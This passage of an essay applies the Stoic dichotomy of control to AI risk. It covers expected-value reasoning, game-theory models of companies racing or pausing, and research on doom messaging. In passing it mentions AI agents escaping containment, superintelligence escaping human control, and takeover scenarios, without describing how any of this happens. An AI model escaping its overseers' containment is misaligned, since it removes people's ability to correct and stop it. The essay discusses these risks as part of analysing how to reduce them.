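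Their sorting also depends on changing who is acting. Bolaños is thinking of one professor when he puts conscious machines beyond control, but of all of us together when he puts governance within it. One professor can't dictate a national AI law or what AI companies invent, and all of us together could decide not to build conscious machines. If the actor stays the same, both problems are probably within control or both beyond it.

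The proposal works better as advice to each group to look at its own powers, since designers can change designs and legislators can change laws. The same advice can be right for one person and wrong for another. An opinion piece in Roar News, a student newspaper, draws on the Stoics to argue that we should focus on how we respond to changes rather than on controlling them. That suits most students, who have little influence over AI, but it would be an evasion for the head of an AI company, who is causing some of the changes.

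### Three meanings of control

The word "control" has at least three meanings in these debates, and it is easy to move from one to another without noticing.

| Meaning | What one wants to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control over one's own acts | What can I choose to do? | The engineer decides whether to apply for a job |
| Influence on an outcome | How much does my action change the probability? | A grant makes it slightly more likely that AI companies adopt a safety test |
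| Human control over an AI system | Can people direct, correct and stop it? | OpenAI failed to contain its agents in July |

Epictetus wrote about control over one's own acts, whereas AI researchers usually mean human control over an AI system. For example, Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people can't fully control advanced AI. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that some kinds of control may be possible in easier cases, and a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable.

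Suppose someone accepts his conclusion and reasons as follows:

1. People couldn't control a superintelligence.
2. It is pointless to work on what people can't control.
3. So it is pointless to work on whether anyone builds a superintelligence.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if Yampolskiy is right, because step 1 is about a machine that already exists and step 3 is about decisions that companies and governments make before then. They can still make those decisions differently, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model, and the decisions matter more if step 1 is true. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, warned about losing control of our civilisation and therefore called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The laboratories carried on, so the letter may have had little influence, but it addressed a decision that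 they could have made differently.

Things can also go badly when people control their AI systems. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, distinguish losing control of AI from losing the ability to shape the world as we want. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. For example, people could use obedient AI systems to flood the courts with fake evidence, and judges would then lose much of their ability to reach fair verdicts. Concentration of power is a more serious case. A company with perfect control over a very powerful AI system could leave everyone else with very little.

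Chin and colleagues require that the goal not be a foregone conclusion. Anyone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow will get their wish, but nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway.

People can also mistake control over their own actions for influence over the problem. The engineer could stop using chatbots tomorrow, and because that is entirely up to her, it may feel like a better use of her effort than an uncertain career in safety research. But losing one customer would have almost no effect on how companies develop AI.

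Chin and colleagues add that control depends on who is acting and at what level. Humanity may be able to decide whether to build superintelligence even if an individual engineer can't, and although no single person can prevent it, a coalition of governments might.

People also say that something is beyond control when they only mean that they can't think of a way to control it. Yampolskiy quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distinguishes a mathematical proof that something is impossible from "I can't see any way to do that." Someone who gives up on a problem should know which of these is their reason. Most claims that nobody can influence the development of AI rest on the second.

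### Partial control

Even with the meanings separated, most things that matter are only partly within our control. A host of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast gives the example of health. He can't guarantee that he stays healthy, but he can improve his chances by not smoking. Bolaños replies that a Stoic should still pay attention to health, because our actions matter and calling a doctor can make the difference to a recovery. He is right to reject the ancient lazy argument, which says that there is no point in acting if the outcome is already fixed. But his answer doesn't fit a simple division between what we control and what we don't, because Epictetus put the body beyond our power, and the reason to call a doctor is that doing so influences the body.

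William Irvine, an American philosopher who has written popular books on Stoicism, adds a third category for things over which we have some control. A tennis player, for example, has no control over whether the sun rises but some control over whether she wins (summarised in BMCR 2009). Irvine advises her to replace the external goal of winning with the internal goal of competing as hard as she can. He likewise advises an employee to aim to work as hard as possible rather than to win the boss's approval (The Christian Century).

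This is a version of the Stoic answer that the goal is to act well, not to secure the result. It suits people who work on AI risk because they may never learn whether they made a difference. It is also fairer because, as Murray points out, if we judge acts by their actual consequences, unforeseen bad luck can turn a reasonable choice into a wrong one. A foundation that pays for a well-designed safety test hasn't necessarily chosen badly if the companies ignore the test. Someone who uses expected value can agree, because the expected value of a grant depends on what the foundation could know when it made the grant.

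But an internal goal doesn't help anyone choose what to work on. Irvine's player has already decided to play tennis. The engineer would meet her internal goal equally well by working as hard as possible in safety research, in government or in her present job. To choose between them, she has to ask what her work would change in each.

No one can define acting well without some reference to results. A player with beautiful strokes isn't playing well if every ball goes into the net. Murray illustrates partial control with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses its actions and chance partly determines what follows. The agent should follow the optimal policy, the rule for choosing actions that gives the best results on average, even though any particular attempt may go badly. The agent controls its choices and not the environment, but the policy is optimal only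 because of its expected effect on the environment. For the foundation, then, acting well means looking carefully for the grants with the highest expected value and being honest about the evidence, so the board still has to estimate its influence.

Control over one's own acts isn't complete either. Irvine claims in Farnam Street that we can control our responses "with a little bit of effort". *Strengthening the military stoic tradition*, an article on resilience among soldiers and emergency workers, notes that applying the dichotomy takes deliberate reflection, which people can't do when they need all their attention to survive. The podcast hosts object that companies build apps to overwhelm users' self-control. Organisations have the same problem on a larger scale, because their departments and staff have their own goals. For example, a foundation's board may vote for bold grants and find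 that cautious staff never propose any.

### Degrees of influence

It is better to ask how much an action changes the probability of an outcome than whether one controls the outcome. Suppose a project lowers the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people from 10% to 9.9999%. That is a cut of one in a million, and in expectation it saves

1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 lives.

Anyone who applied a yes-or-no test would discard the project, since nobody would call a one-in-a-million change control. Even a rule that excluded only influence below 1% would rule out projects worth up to 80 million lives in expectation, because it doesn't account for what is at stake.

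Such small numbers arise whenever many people contribute to one result. If 1,000 engineers working together could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, each would lower it by one in a million on average. Each could truthfully say that the outcome was beyond her control, but if they all declined to do the work for that reason, the expected loss would be 8 million lives.

The board's $10 million grant for a safety test has a 2% chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the grant saves 0.02 × 0.001 × 8 billion = 160,000 lives in expectation, although 98% of the time it achieves nothing. The cheapest vaccination programmes save a life for about $3,000, so the same money would save roughly 3,300 lives, and far more reliably. The board's estimate would have to be almost 50 times too high for vaccination to be the better choice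 on this measure. Errors that large are quite possible in this field, and some people doubt that anyone should act on very small probabilities at all. These are reasons to examine the estimate, but they don't justify treating the board's influence as zero.

The result of a yes-or-no test also depends on how one describes the problem. "AI takeover" sounds uncontrollable, while "whether this company runs this safety test before its next release" sounds manageable, even when the safety test is part of preventing a takeover. Measuring how much one can influence the same final outcome in both cases avoids this.

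Influence can also grow. The engineer may have no say over any company's safety policy this year but considerable say in five years, if she learns the field and people come to trust her judgement. If she sorts her options only by what she controls today, she will overlook the ones that would increase her influence later.

### Where the criterion still helps

The criterion is useful for limiting wasted worry. Murray gives the Stoic view that a person who obsesses over things outside their control suffers needlessly. If the engineer spends her evenings reading forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive, and no plausible forecast would change what she does next, she loses time and sleep without benefiting from the reading.

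A useful rule is to try to change what one can influence, and to learn about the rest as far as it affects a decision. A farmer can't control the weather but still needs the forecast. Similarly, the engineer can't set the pace of AI progress, but if a short timeline would make her skip two years of retraining and apply for jobs now, she should read at least enough about timelines to make that choice.

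The criterion also helps people find a next step when a goal, such as preventing an AI catastrophe, is too large to act on. If the board keeps asking which part of the problem anyone could change, it may get from competition between companies to the lack of a common safety test, and from there to a team that could build one. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue*, favour a similar shift of attention, from the worst conceivable consequences to how AI becomes part of society, which any future with AI depends on. People may settle for a step because it is easy, so once the board has found something it can do, it still needs to estimate how much the action would reduce the risk.

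### Why low control can call for more work

Car manufacturers use controllability in nearly the opposite way. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, covers faults such as a steering system that suddenly turns the wheels by itself. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and whether the driver or other people could avoid the harm. Together, these ratings determine how rigorous the manufacturer's safety work must be, on a scale from A to D, with D the strictest.

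Manufacturers must do more work when drivers have less control over a hazard. For a hazard that could kill people in a common driving situation, the requirement is level B if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, level C if at least 90% but fewer than 99% could, and level D if fewer than 90% could.

This is consistent with the sensible part of the controllability criterion, because the driver and the manufacturer act at different times. A driver can't repair the steering at motorway speed, but the manufacturer can design it properly before selling the car. Similarly, Yampolskiy thinks any method of giving a superintelligence safe motives would probably have to be part of the system's original design, not added after release.

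A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If there is a chance *f* that a powerful AI system fails dangerously, and a chance *r* that people then recover control, the probability of catastrophe is

*f* × (1 − *r*).

Suppose a research project lowers *f* from 10% to 9%. If people would recover control nine times out of ten, the project lowers the probability of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%, a cut of 0.1 percentage points. If they could never recover control, the project lowers that probability from 10% to 9%, a cut of 1 percentage point, so the same work reduces the risk by ten times as much.

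The comparison with cars has a limit, because the standard assumes that a careful manufacturer can make the steering safe enough to sell. Nobody has shown this for superintelligence. If Yampolskiy is right that full control is impossible, more rigorous engineering may leave *f* far too high, and the foundation might do more good by funding efforts to stop or delay construction, provided those efforts are likely enough to work.

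## Whether attention to control leads to inaction

The danger of a rule that directs effort towards what one can influence is that someone who follows it honestly could end up doing nothing, because most of what matters about AI looks far beyond any one person's power. She might decide that the outcome is already settled, or that it is open but her own influence on it is too small to matter. If she runs a company, she might see no point in holding back because a competitor will go ahead anyway. These are separate arguments, and the one about competitors is sometimes correct.

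### If the outcome is already fixed

The ancient lazy argument starts from the idea that fate decides everything. Cicero, in *de Fato*, a treatise on fate from 44 BC, gives the example of someone who is ill and wonders whether to call a doctor. The reasoning, in sections 28 and 29, goes like this:

1. Fate has decided either that you will recover or that you won't.
2. If you are going to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
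3. If you aren't, you won't recover whether or not you call one.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero points out that anyone who accepted this argument would spend their whole life doing nothing. He adds that the argument doesn't need fate, since it seems just as strong if "you will recover" has simply always been true or always been false. Few people who work on AI believe in fate, but many of them make forecasts, and people can easily take a confident forecast as a fact that nobody can alter.

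Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, had a good reply, which Cicero reports in section 30. He called some outcomes simple, meaning that they will happen whatever anyone does. Others come about only through particular acts, and then fate includes the acts as well. Laius, for example, can't be fated to father Oedipus without also being fated to sleep with a woman. Likewise, if a patient recovers because a doctor treats him, he was fated to call the doctor as well as to recover.

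The argument therefore goes wrong at step 2. "You will recover" doesn't imply "you would recover even if you stayed at home". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* explains that even if earlier causes determine everything that happens, it could still be true that the patient would die without treatment. To decide whether to call the doctor, the patient only needs to know what difference calling would make, which is its counterfactual impact.

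Bolaños, the philosopher who applies Stoicism to AI, credits the lazy argument to Carneades, a Greek sceptic who he says used it to mock the Stoics (AITEC Philosophy Podcast). This is probably a mistake. Cicero names no author for the argument and mentions Carneades only later, in section 31, as a critic of Chrysippus's reply. Carneades was also only around seven when Chrysippus died in about 207 BC, so Chrysippus must have been answering somebody else.

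Carneades instead argued that if earlier causes determined everything, nothing would be in our power. But some things are in our power, so earlier causes don't determine everything. He may not have believed this himself, because he often devised arguments to make people suspend judgement, according to O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*. The patient doesn't have to choose between Carneades and Chrysippus, since he can call the doctor on either view.

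Carneades also argued that a prediction is true if things turn out as it says, but its being true doesn't make them turn out that way. If someone predicts today that superintelligence will exist by 2035, and it does, the prediction was true all along, but only because thousands of people spent the intervening years building superintelligence.

Bolaños finds the lazy argument in claims that the singularity, the point at which AI advances beyond human understanding, is inevitable or impossible. He is right about the danger, but either claim could be true. If the singularity were impossible, preparing for it would be a waste of time. Calling it inevitable becomes a fallacy only when someone adds that nothing anyone does will make a difference.

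Superintelligence will arrive only if people keep raising money, building data centres and training models, so it isn't a simple outcome for humanity. It may be close to one for the engineer, since her actions probably won't change whether it arrives. But much can remain open even when the broad outcome is settled. Cicero's example of a simple outcome is that Socrates will die on a particular day, and O'Keefe objects that the day depends partly on what Socrates does. Only the fact that he will die some time is settled. Similarly, it could be certain that somebody will eventually build superintelligence, while the date, the builder and the safety precautions all depend on what people decide.

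Safety work can be more valuable if superintelligence is certain to arrive. Suppose a project would lower the chance that superintelligence, once built, causes a catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%. If there is a 50% chance that anyone builds it, the project lowers the overall risk by 0.05 percentage points. If someone is certain to build it, the project lowers the risk by 0.1 points, twice as much. Only attempts to prevent superintelligence from being built lose their value if it is inevitable, so someone who becomes convinced that it is should perhaps change projects but has no reason to stop work.

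One Stoic image does suggest resignation. Zeno, who founded the school, and Chrysippus supposedly compared people to a dog tied to a cart, which can trot along willingly or be dragged. This seems to mean that the dog's choice affects its comfort but not where it ends up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chrysippus probably didn't mean this, because he held that our acts help to bring about what happens. Anyone who applies the image to AI has to show that AI's whole course is settled, which takes more than a strong conviction that AI is advancing.

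### If one person's share is too small to matter

Someone can accept all this and still doubt that her own contribution counts. Suppose a government is considering a law requiring safety tests for AI models, and the law would be worth a million units of good. Enough letters from the public would persuade ministers to act, and the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100,000.

If 30,000 other people write, the engineer's letter decides the matter only if the number needed is exactly 30,001. The chance of that is 1 in 100,000. It would be the same if 5,000 or 80,000 other people wrote, so she doesn't have to guess how many will. Her letter has an expected value of

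1/100,000 × 1,000,000 = 10 units.

It will almost certainly change nothing, but it is worth sending if it costs her less than 10 units.

Elections provide better numbers. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012), in *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?*, used polls from the week before the 2008 American presidential election to estimate the chance that one vote would decide it. The chance averaged about 1 in 60 million across the country and was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. If electing the better candidate was worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, or $30 billion in total, an average vote was worth $500 to the country and a vote in one of those four states was worth $3,000.

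Those figures assume that the voter knows which candidate is better. If she has only a 60% chance of being right, the expected value of her vote falls from $500 to (0.6 − 0.4) × $500 = $100, which is still a good return on an hour of her time.

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response* (2019), the philosopher Mark Budolfson objects to reasoning from averages in this way. Thresholds may be buffered, meaning that a system has enough slack to absorb small changes. A shop that regularly throws away unsold chicken may order the same amount next week whether or not one customer buys some. More than 1,000 people signed November's statement against Anthropic's risk-taking, and the newspapers would almost certainly have reported the same thing with one signature fewer.

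A buffer makes little difference to the expected effect of acting if you have no idea how close the threshold is. Suppose ministers count letters only in complete thousands, and the number they need is equally likely to be any of the 100 multiples of 1,000 up to 100,000. The engineer's letter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing a thousand, and that thousand has a 1 in 100 chance of being the one that reaches the number needed. Her chance of changing the outcome is therefore 1 in 100,000, as before. Her letter is less likely to change the count, but if it does, the count rises by 1,000 instead of 1.

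Budolfson's objection is stronger when people know something about the threshold. A voter in a state that one party always wins by 20 points can be confident that her vote won't decide the result. If the engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that the ministers have already made up their minds, her letter is worth 1 unit instead of 10. So it is a mistake to assume that one more contribution will have the average effect, and it is worth finding out how the decision will be made. Even if the letter is worth only 1 unit, that may still justify spending ten minutes on it.

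A different criticism is that this way of calculating leaves out institutions. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, Amia Srinivasan (2015) made this criticism of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. She complained that effective altruists treat the individual, rather than the community, class or state, as the proper subject of moral thought, and that they don't try to understand how power works. For example, an engineer who asks only what her letter would do may never ask why AI companies have so much influence over the ministers who will read it.

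She can use the same formula to evaluate organising a campaign. If the campaign brings in 1,000 extra letters, the chance of deciding the matter rises to about 1 in 100, and the campaign is worth 10,000 units. Brian Berkey (2018) defends effective altruism along these lines in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, arguing that its principles support institutional change whenever that would do the most good. Coefficient Giving, a large funder, has acted on such a judgement by supporting the American housing movement.

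This reply is correct, but it doesn't answer all of the criticism. The effects of a campaign or a new regulator are much harder to estimate than those of a malaria drug, so people who like calculation may keep choosing the drug. That is a bias in how they use the method, and they can correct for it.

Careful reasoning about control can also lead to inaction when the outcome depends on more than one party. Suppose two AI companies would both benefit from a safety law that will pass only if both support it. If each expects the other to stay silent, each correctly concludes that its own support would achieve nothing, and the law fails. More careful calculation wouldn't help, because each company needs a reason to expect the other's support.

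### If others will go ahead anyway

Morton, the sociologist who wrote with Bolaños, describes this reasoning in Silicon Valley, where companies admit that AI could cause serious harm but say they have to develop it quickly because the Chinese may do so first. The engineer could make a similar argument about a job that another candidate would take. A small game-theory model shows when the argument works for companies and states.

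Two companies each decide whether to pause development of more powerful AI or race ahead. The numbers are one company's payoffs, and its rival faces the same choice and payoffs.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Both do best if both pause. The worst result for either is to pause alone. Let *q* be the probability that the rival pauses. Then

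value of pausing = 4*q*

value of racing = 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*

Pausing is at least as good as racing when 4*q* ≥ 2 + *q*, or when *q* is at least 2/3. A company that gives its rival a 50% chance of pausing should race, because racing is worth 2.5 and pausing only 2. If the rival has the same doubt, it races too, which makes both companies' doubts correct and leaves each with 2 instead of the 4 they would have got if both had paused.

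Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 3*q*, which is more than the value of pausing, 4*q*, for every value of *q*. Pausing is never best, even for a company that is certain its rival will pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the earlier version a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

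Which game the companies are in depends largely on how dangerous they think AI is. If a company expects a superintelligence built in a hurry to escape everyone's control, 3 may be too high a value for winning the race. If it expects to control the system and dominate the world economy, 5 may be too low. Two executives can therefore agree on what their competitors will do and still disagree about whether to pause.

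In the stag hunt, each company only needs to be convinced that the other will pause, so inspections and public commitments can be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections would only show each company that the other had an incentive to cheat. A joint pause would be stable only if racing alone carried a penalty of more than 1 unit, perhaps through a law or a treaty. A penalty of 2 would reduce the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3 and turn the dilemma into the stag hunt.

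Real races have more than two competitors, which makes trust harder. Suppose a company has five rivals, and the pause fails if any one of them races. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all five pause is about 59% (0.9⁵), which is below the two-thirds the company needs.

A company with a large lead risks less by pausing alone, because it may still be ahead or level afterwards. If its payoff in that case is 1.5 instead of 0, pausing is worth 4*q* + 1.5(1 − *q*) and is the better choice once *q* reaches 1/3.

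Anthropic changed its policy in roughly this direction in February 2026. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to race, because if it paused while behind, it could lose its influence over the technology without slowing anyone else by much.

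But the change also affects what rivals should expect. If they believed the old promise, they could count on Anthropic to stop when its safeguards fell short, and in the stag hunt they would then have had a reason to stop too. The new policy gives them much less assurance. If every company adopted the same rule, only the leader would ever have to pause, and in a close race nobody would. One can answer that rivals may never have believed the old promise, and that a company does better to admit what it would do under pressure than to break its word later. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it doesn't give rivals a reason to stop.

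A small step the other way came in September. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then promised to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

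So a company can sometimes influence what a competitor does, rather than only adapt to it. This example is limited, though, because letting evaluators in is a much smaller concession than pausing, and neither company promised to slow down as part of that commitment. The evaluators would be most useful if the companies later agreed to pause, because they could tell each company whether the other was complying.

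Anthropic's six-week training delay in November is also weak evidence about what it would do in a closer race. It shows that the company will sometimes accept a delay, but six weeks is a small setback for a company whose pace of progress has nearly doubled. An open-ended pause with a rival about to overtake it would be a much harder decision.

A company that stops can delay AI development even if others go ahead anyway. If its rivals reach the same point six months later, safety researchers and governments have six more months to prepare. Whether that delay justifies stopping depends on what they could do with the time, and on whether the company that gets there first is more careless than the one that stopped.

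### Whether messages of doom discourage people

Even if the lazy argument is a fallacy, people may still give up when they hear that disaster is coming. The closest thing to direct evidence concerns jobs. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents who thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers controlled for political and social differences.

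A correlation like this could arise because people who already distrust politics also distrust AI, so the researchers also ran experiments. They asked 1,202 people in Britain to imagine a future in which AI either eliminates more jobs than it creates or does the opposite. Those who imagined net job losses trusted democratic institutions less and were less willing to engage politically with future AI. A separate experiment with 1,200 Americans produced the same pattern, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*, which calls the effect very large.

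This evidence is a warning for anyone who wants public pressure on AI companies, but it has limits. Every participant imagined either a gloomy or a cheerful future, so the gap between the groups could come partly from the cheerful future making people more engaged. The researchers measured what people said they were willing to do, which may differ from what they do. Losing jobs is also a different kind of threat from losing control of AI. The European survey dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and its average answer was 3.16 on a scale from 1 to 5, barely on the pessimistic side.

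Messages about extinction seem poor at getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, and existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the strongest. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives.

A larger trial supports the same conclusion. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Human extinction came last, with 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The essay adds that PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew only about 300 people to its biggest protest yet, in London. Turnout could have been low for many reasons, so the trial is stronger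 evidence than the protest.

Neither result shows that talk of extinction makes people passive. A message can rank last and still persuade more people to act than no message would, so researchers would have to compare the two to show that it discourages action.

Messages about AI risk may also work better if they end with catastrophe rather than begin with it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which American conservatives and liberals reacted to such messages. The research firm concluded that one narrative in favour of safety rules worked with men and women on both sides. The narrative starts with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moves on to the break-in at Hugging Face, and ends with future catastrophe. Focus groups are good for finding a message like this, but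 they can't show how many people would act on it.

People can become more worried about AI risk after hearing about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard event about a book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Afterwards the median estimate was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. But these people had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote the book. The survey also covered only opinions, so it doesn't show whether anyone later acted on their concern or despaired.

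Making the threat seem closer may not help either. In a March 2024 survey experiment, Menon and Zhang told different groups of Americans that AI capable of threatening their jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than the others (UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*). The survey is more than two years old, and people who have since watched AI change their workplace might react differently.

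Climate research offers some indirect evidence. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 1,654 American parents a factual climate report, an AI-written letter as if from a person in the future, or an AI-written letter as if from their own future child. Both letters increased parents' concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or donations to an environmental charity. The result may not carry over to AI campaigns, which are much less familiar than climate campaigns. A message might also have more effect if it gave people something definite to do.

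FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm. Granulo suggests telling people that the future of AI "is not predetermined" and that democratic choices can shape it (LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*). This advice is sensible and the message is true, but Granulo's experiments don't show that the advice works, because they varied whether AI would destroy or create jobs, not whether people could do anything about it.

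If the foundation wants to pay for public campaigns, it could fund that missing experiment cheaply. One group would read about the danger, another would read the same text plus a specific action that might help, and a third would read nothing about AI. The researchers should then count how many people in each group write to a politician or attend a meeting, because the foundation would learn much less from asking them how they feel, though that would be easier.

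### Which forms of the criterion lead to inaction

The objection that attention to control leads to inaction is correct when people apply the controllability criterion as a yes-or-no test. Someone who works only on what she controls won't write to ministers about a law, because the ministers control it, and she won't vote either. If everyone reasons this way, nobody puts pressure on the people who do have control.

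It also defeats a more careful version, in which people count small influences but treat everyone else's behaviour as fixed. People who follow that version would send the letter but might overlook the campaign. This mistake can be worse for a company, because its own decision to race is part of the reason its rivals race.

The defensible version counts any change in the probability of an outcome, including changes that come through other people's responses. Under this version, it is still sometimes right to do nothing about a particular problem. If the ministers have already signed the law, the engineer should spend her evening on something else, and a company in a true prisoner's dilemma gains nothing by pausing alone and hoping. The company can still lobby for a penalty that would apply to both itself and its rivals. If it says it would pause if the others did, its willingness to lobby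 for that penalty is a fair test of its sincerity.

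## Weighing scenarios by likelihood and by influence

How much influence people have depends partly on how the future turns out. A safety test that takes three years to develop could matter a great deal if AI advances slowly, but it will come too late if AI advances fast. A foundation deciding whether to pay for the test has to judge how likely each case is and what the test would achieve in it.

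### Where effort changes the most

Extra effort achieves most when success and failure are both plausible. If advanced AI turns out to be easy to make safe, companies will probably manage it without the foundation's money. If nobody can make it safe in the time available, the money won't help.

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* explains this through a dialogue about a company whose boss doesn't take the security of its trading drones seriously enough. Amber hopes that good advice could raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. Coral, a security expert, replies that advice tends to multiply the odds of success rather than add percentage points. If the odds are 1,000,000 to 1 against and advice makes them five times better, they are still 200,000 to 1 against.

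The same fivefold improvement does far more from other starting points:

| Chance of success before | Chance after the odds improve fivefold | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 |

For a small effort, the gain is roughly

*p* × (1 − *p*) × proportional improvement in the odds,

where *p* is the chance of success beforehand. Improving the odds by 10% adds about 2.5 percentage points if *p* is 50%, but only 0.1 points if *p* is 1% or 99%. On a graph, the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve that is steepest in the middle.

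Real projects don't have to follow this curve. A project may have almost no chance because it lacks one thing, such as a competent leader, and a grant that supplies it could immediately raise the chance to 50%. Coral thinks a different drone company under the right person would be a better bet than more advice for the current boss. So the board shouldn't write off a scenario just because the current plan for it is hopeless.

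### Multiplying probability by leverage

An effort's leverage in a scenario is its expected impact if that scenario is the actual one. The effort's expected value is the sum, across all scenarios, of its leverage in each one multiplied by that scenario's probability.

It is tempting to skip the probabilities and plan for the scenario in which one could do the most. Suppose there is a 30% chance that making AI safe is easy, a 30% chance that it is moderately hard and a 40% chance that it is very hard. A research method would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point in the moderate case and do nothing in the others. A scheme for outside inspections would cut it by 0.1 points in the easy case and by 0.5 points in each of the other two. Then

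research method = 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 points

inspections = (0.3 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.38 points

Inspections are the better choice, but a board that assumed the moderate case would think the research twice as good as inspections. It would also overestimate the value of the research more than threefold, so it might pay far too much for it.

The same method works when the scenarios form a continuous range. Suppose the political appetite for regulating AI could turn out to be anything from 0 to 10, with low values more likely. The probability density at *x* is

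(10 − *x*)/50.

A campaign for a good law has most influence at 5. With much less appetite, any law that passes will be too weak, and with much more, politicians will pass a good one unprompted. Its influence at *x* follows the slope of a logistic curve:

1.5*e*^(−1.5(*x* − 5)) / (1 + *e*^(−1.5(*x* − 5)))²

Multiplying the two gives the weight that each level of appetite deserves in the campaign's plans.

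| Appetite for regulation | Probability density | Influence (5 = 100) | Probability × influence (5 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 18 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 18 | 11 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.2 |

The band from 4 to 6 holds about 64% of the weighted influence, so the campaign should prepare mainly for that band, while remembering that there is an 80% chance of ending up outside it. It should also give more than twice as much weight to an appetite of 3 as to an appetite of 7, because the campaign's influence is the same at both but 3 is more likely. Across the whole range, about 59% of the weighted influence lies below 5, so the campaign should favour plans that would still work in a somewhat unfriendly parliament.

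### Dignity, outs and convenient assumptions

These calculations are discouraging for anyone who thinks the chance of success is tiny. Yudkowsky, who does, announced in April 2022, half as an April Fool's joke, that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's new strategy was "Death With Dignity". He worried that people would struggle to stay motivated when "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes how such people might give up on research and lie in bed depressed, or spend their salaries on short-term pleasures, instead of doing whatever has the best chance of working.

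Yudkowsky's remedy was to aim for dignity, which he measured by humanity's log odds of survival. On this scale every doubling of the odds counts the same, however low they start. The scale correctly ranks projects that start from the same low odds. But it works poorly for choosing between scenarios, because it scores the first and fourth rows of the drone table equally, although one raises the probability by 0.0004 percentage points and the other by 33.

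*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) accepts Yudkowsky's goal but not his slogan, which reminds its author of a terminally ill patient accepting death. It prefers "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will almost certainly lose if she only tries to limit the damage. She should instead work out which card could still win her the game (her "out") and play so that she wins if she draws it, even if she probably won't.

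The essay says the two slogans describe the same strategy and differ only in mood, but they may lead people to do different things. Someone seeking dignity can make any small improvement, while someone playing to an out needs a particular route to victory. That focus can be useful, but readers of the essay pointed out that card players know what is in their deck. Nobody has such a list for AI. An apparent out may not work, and other people may have better ones. For example, a donor who believes the only hope is for one careful company to win the race may help that company speed up, and so ruin the chances of an international pause that someone else was close to arranging.

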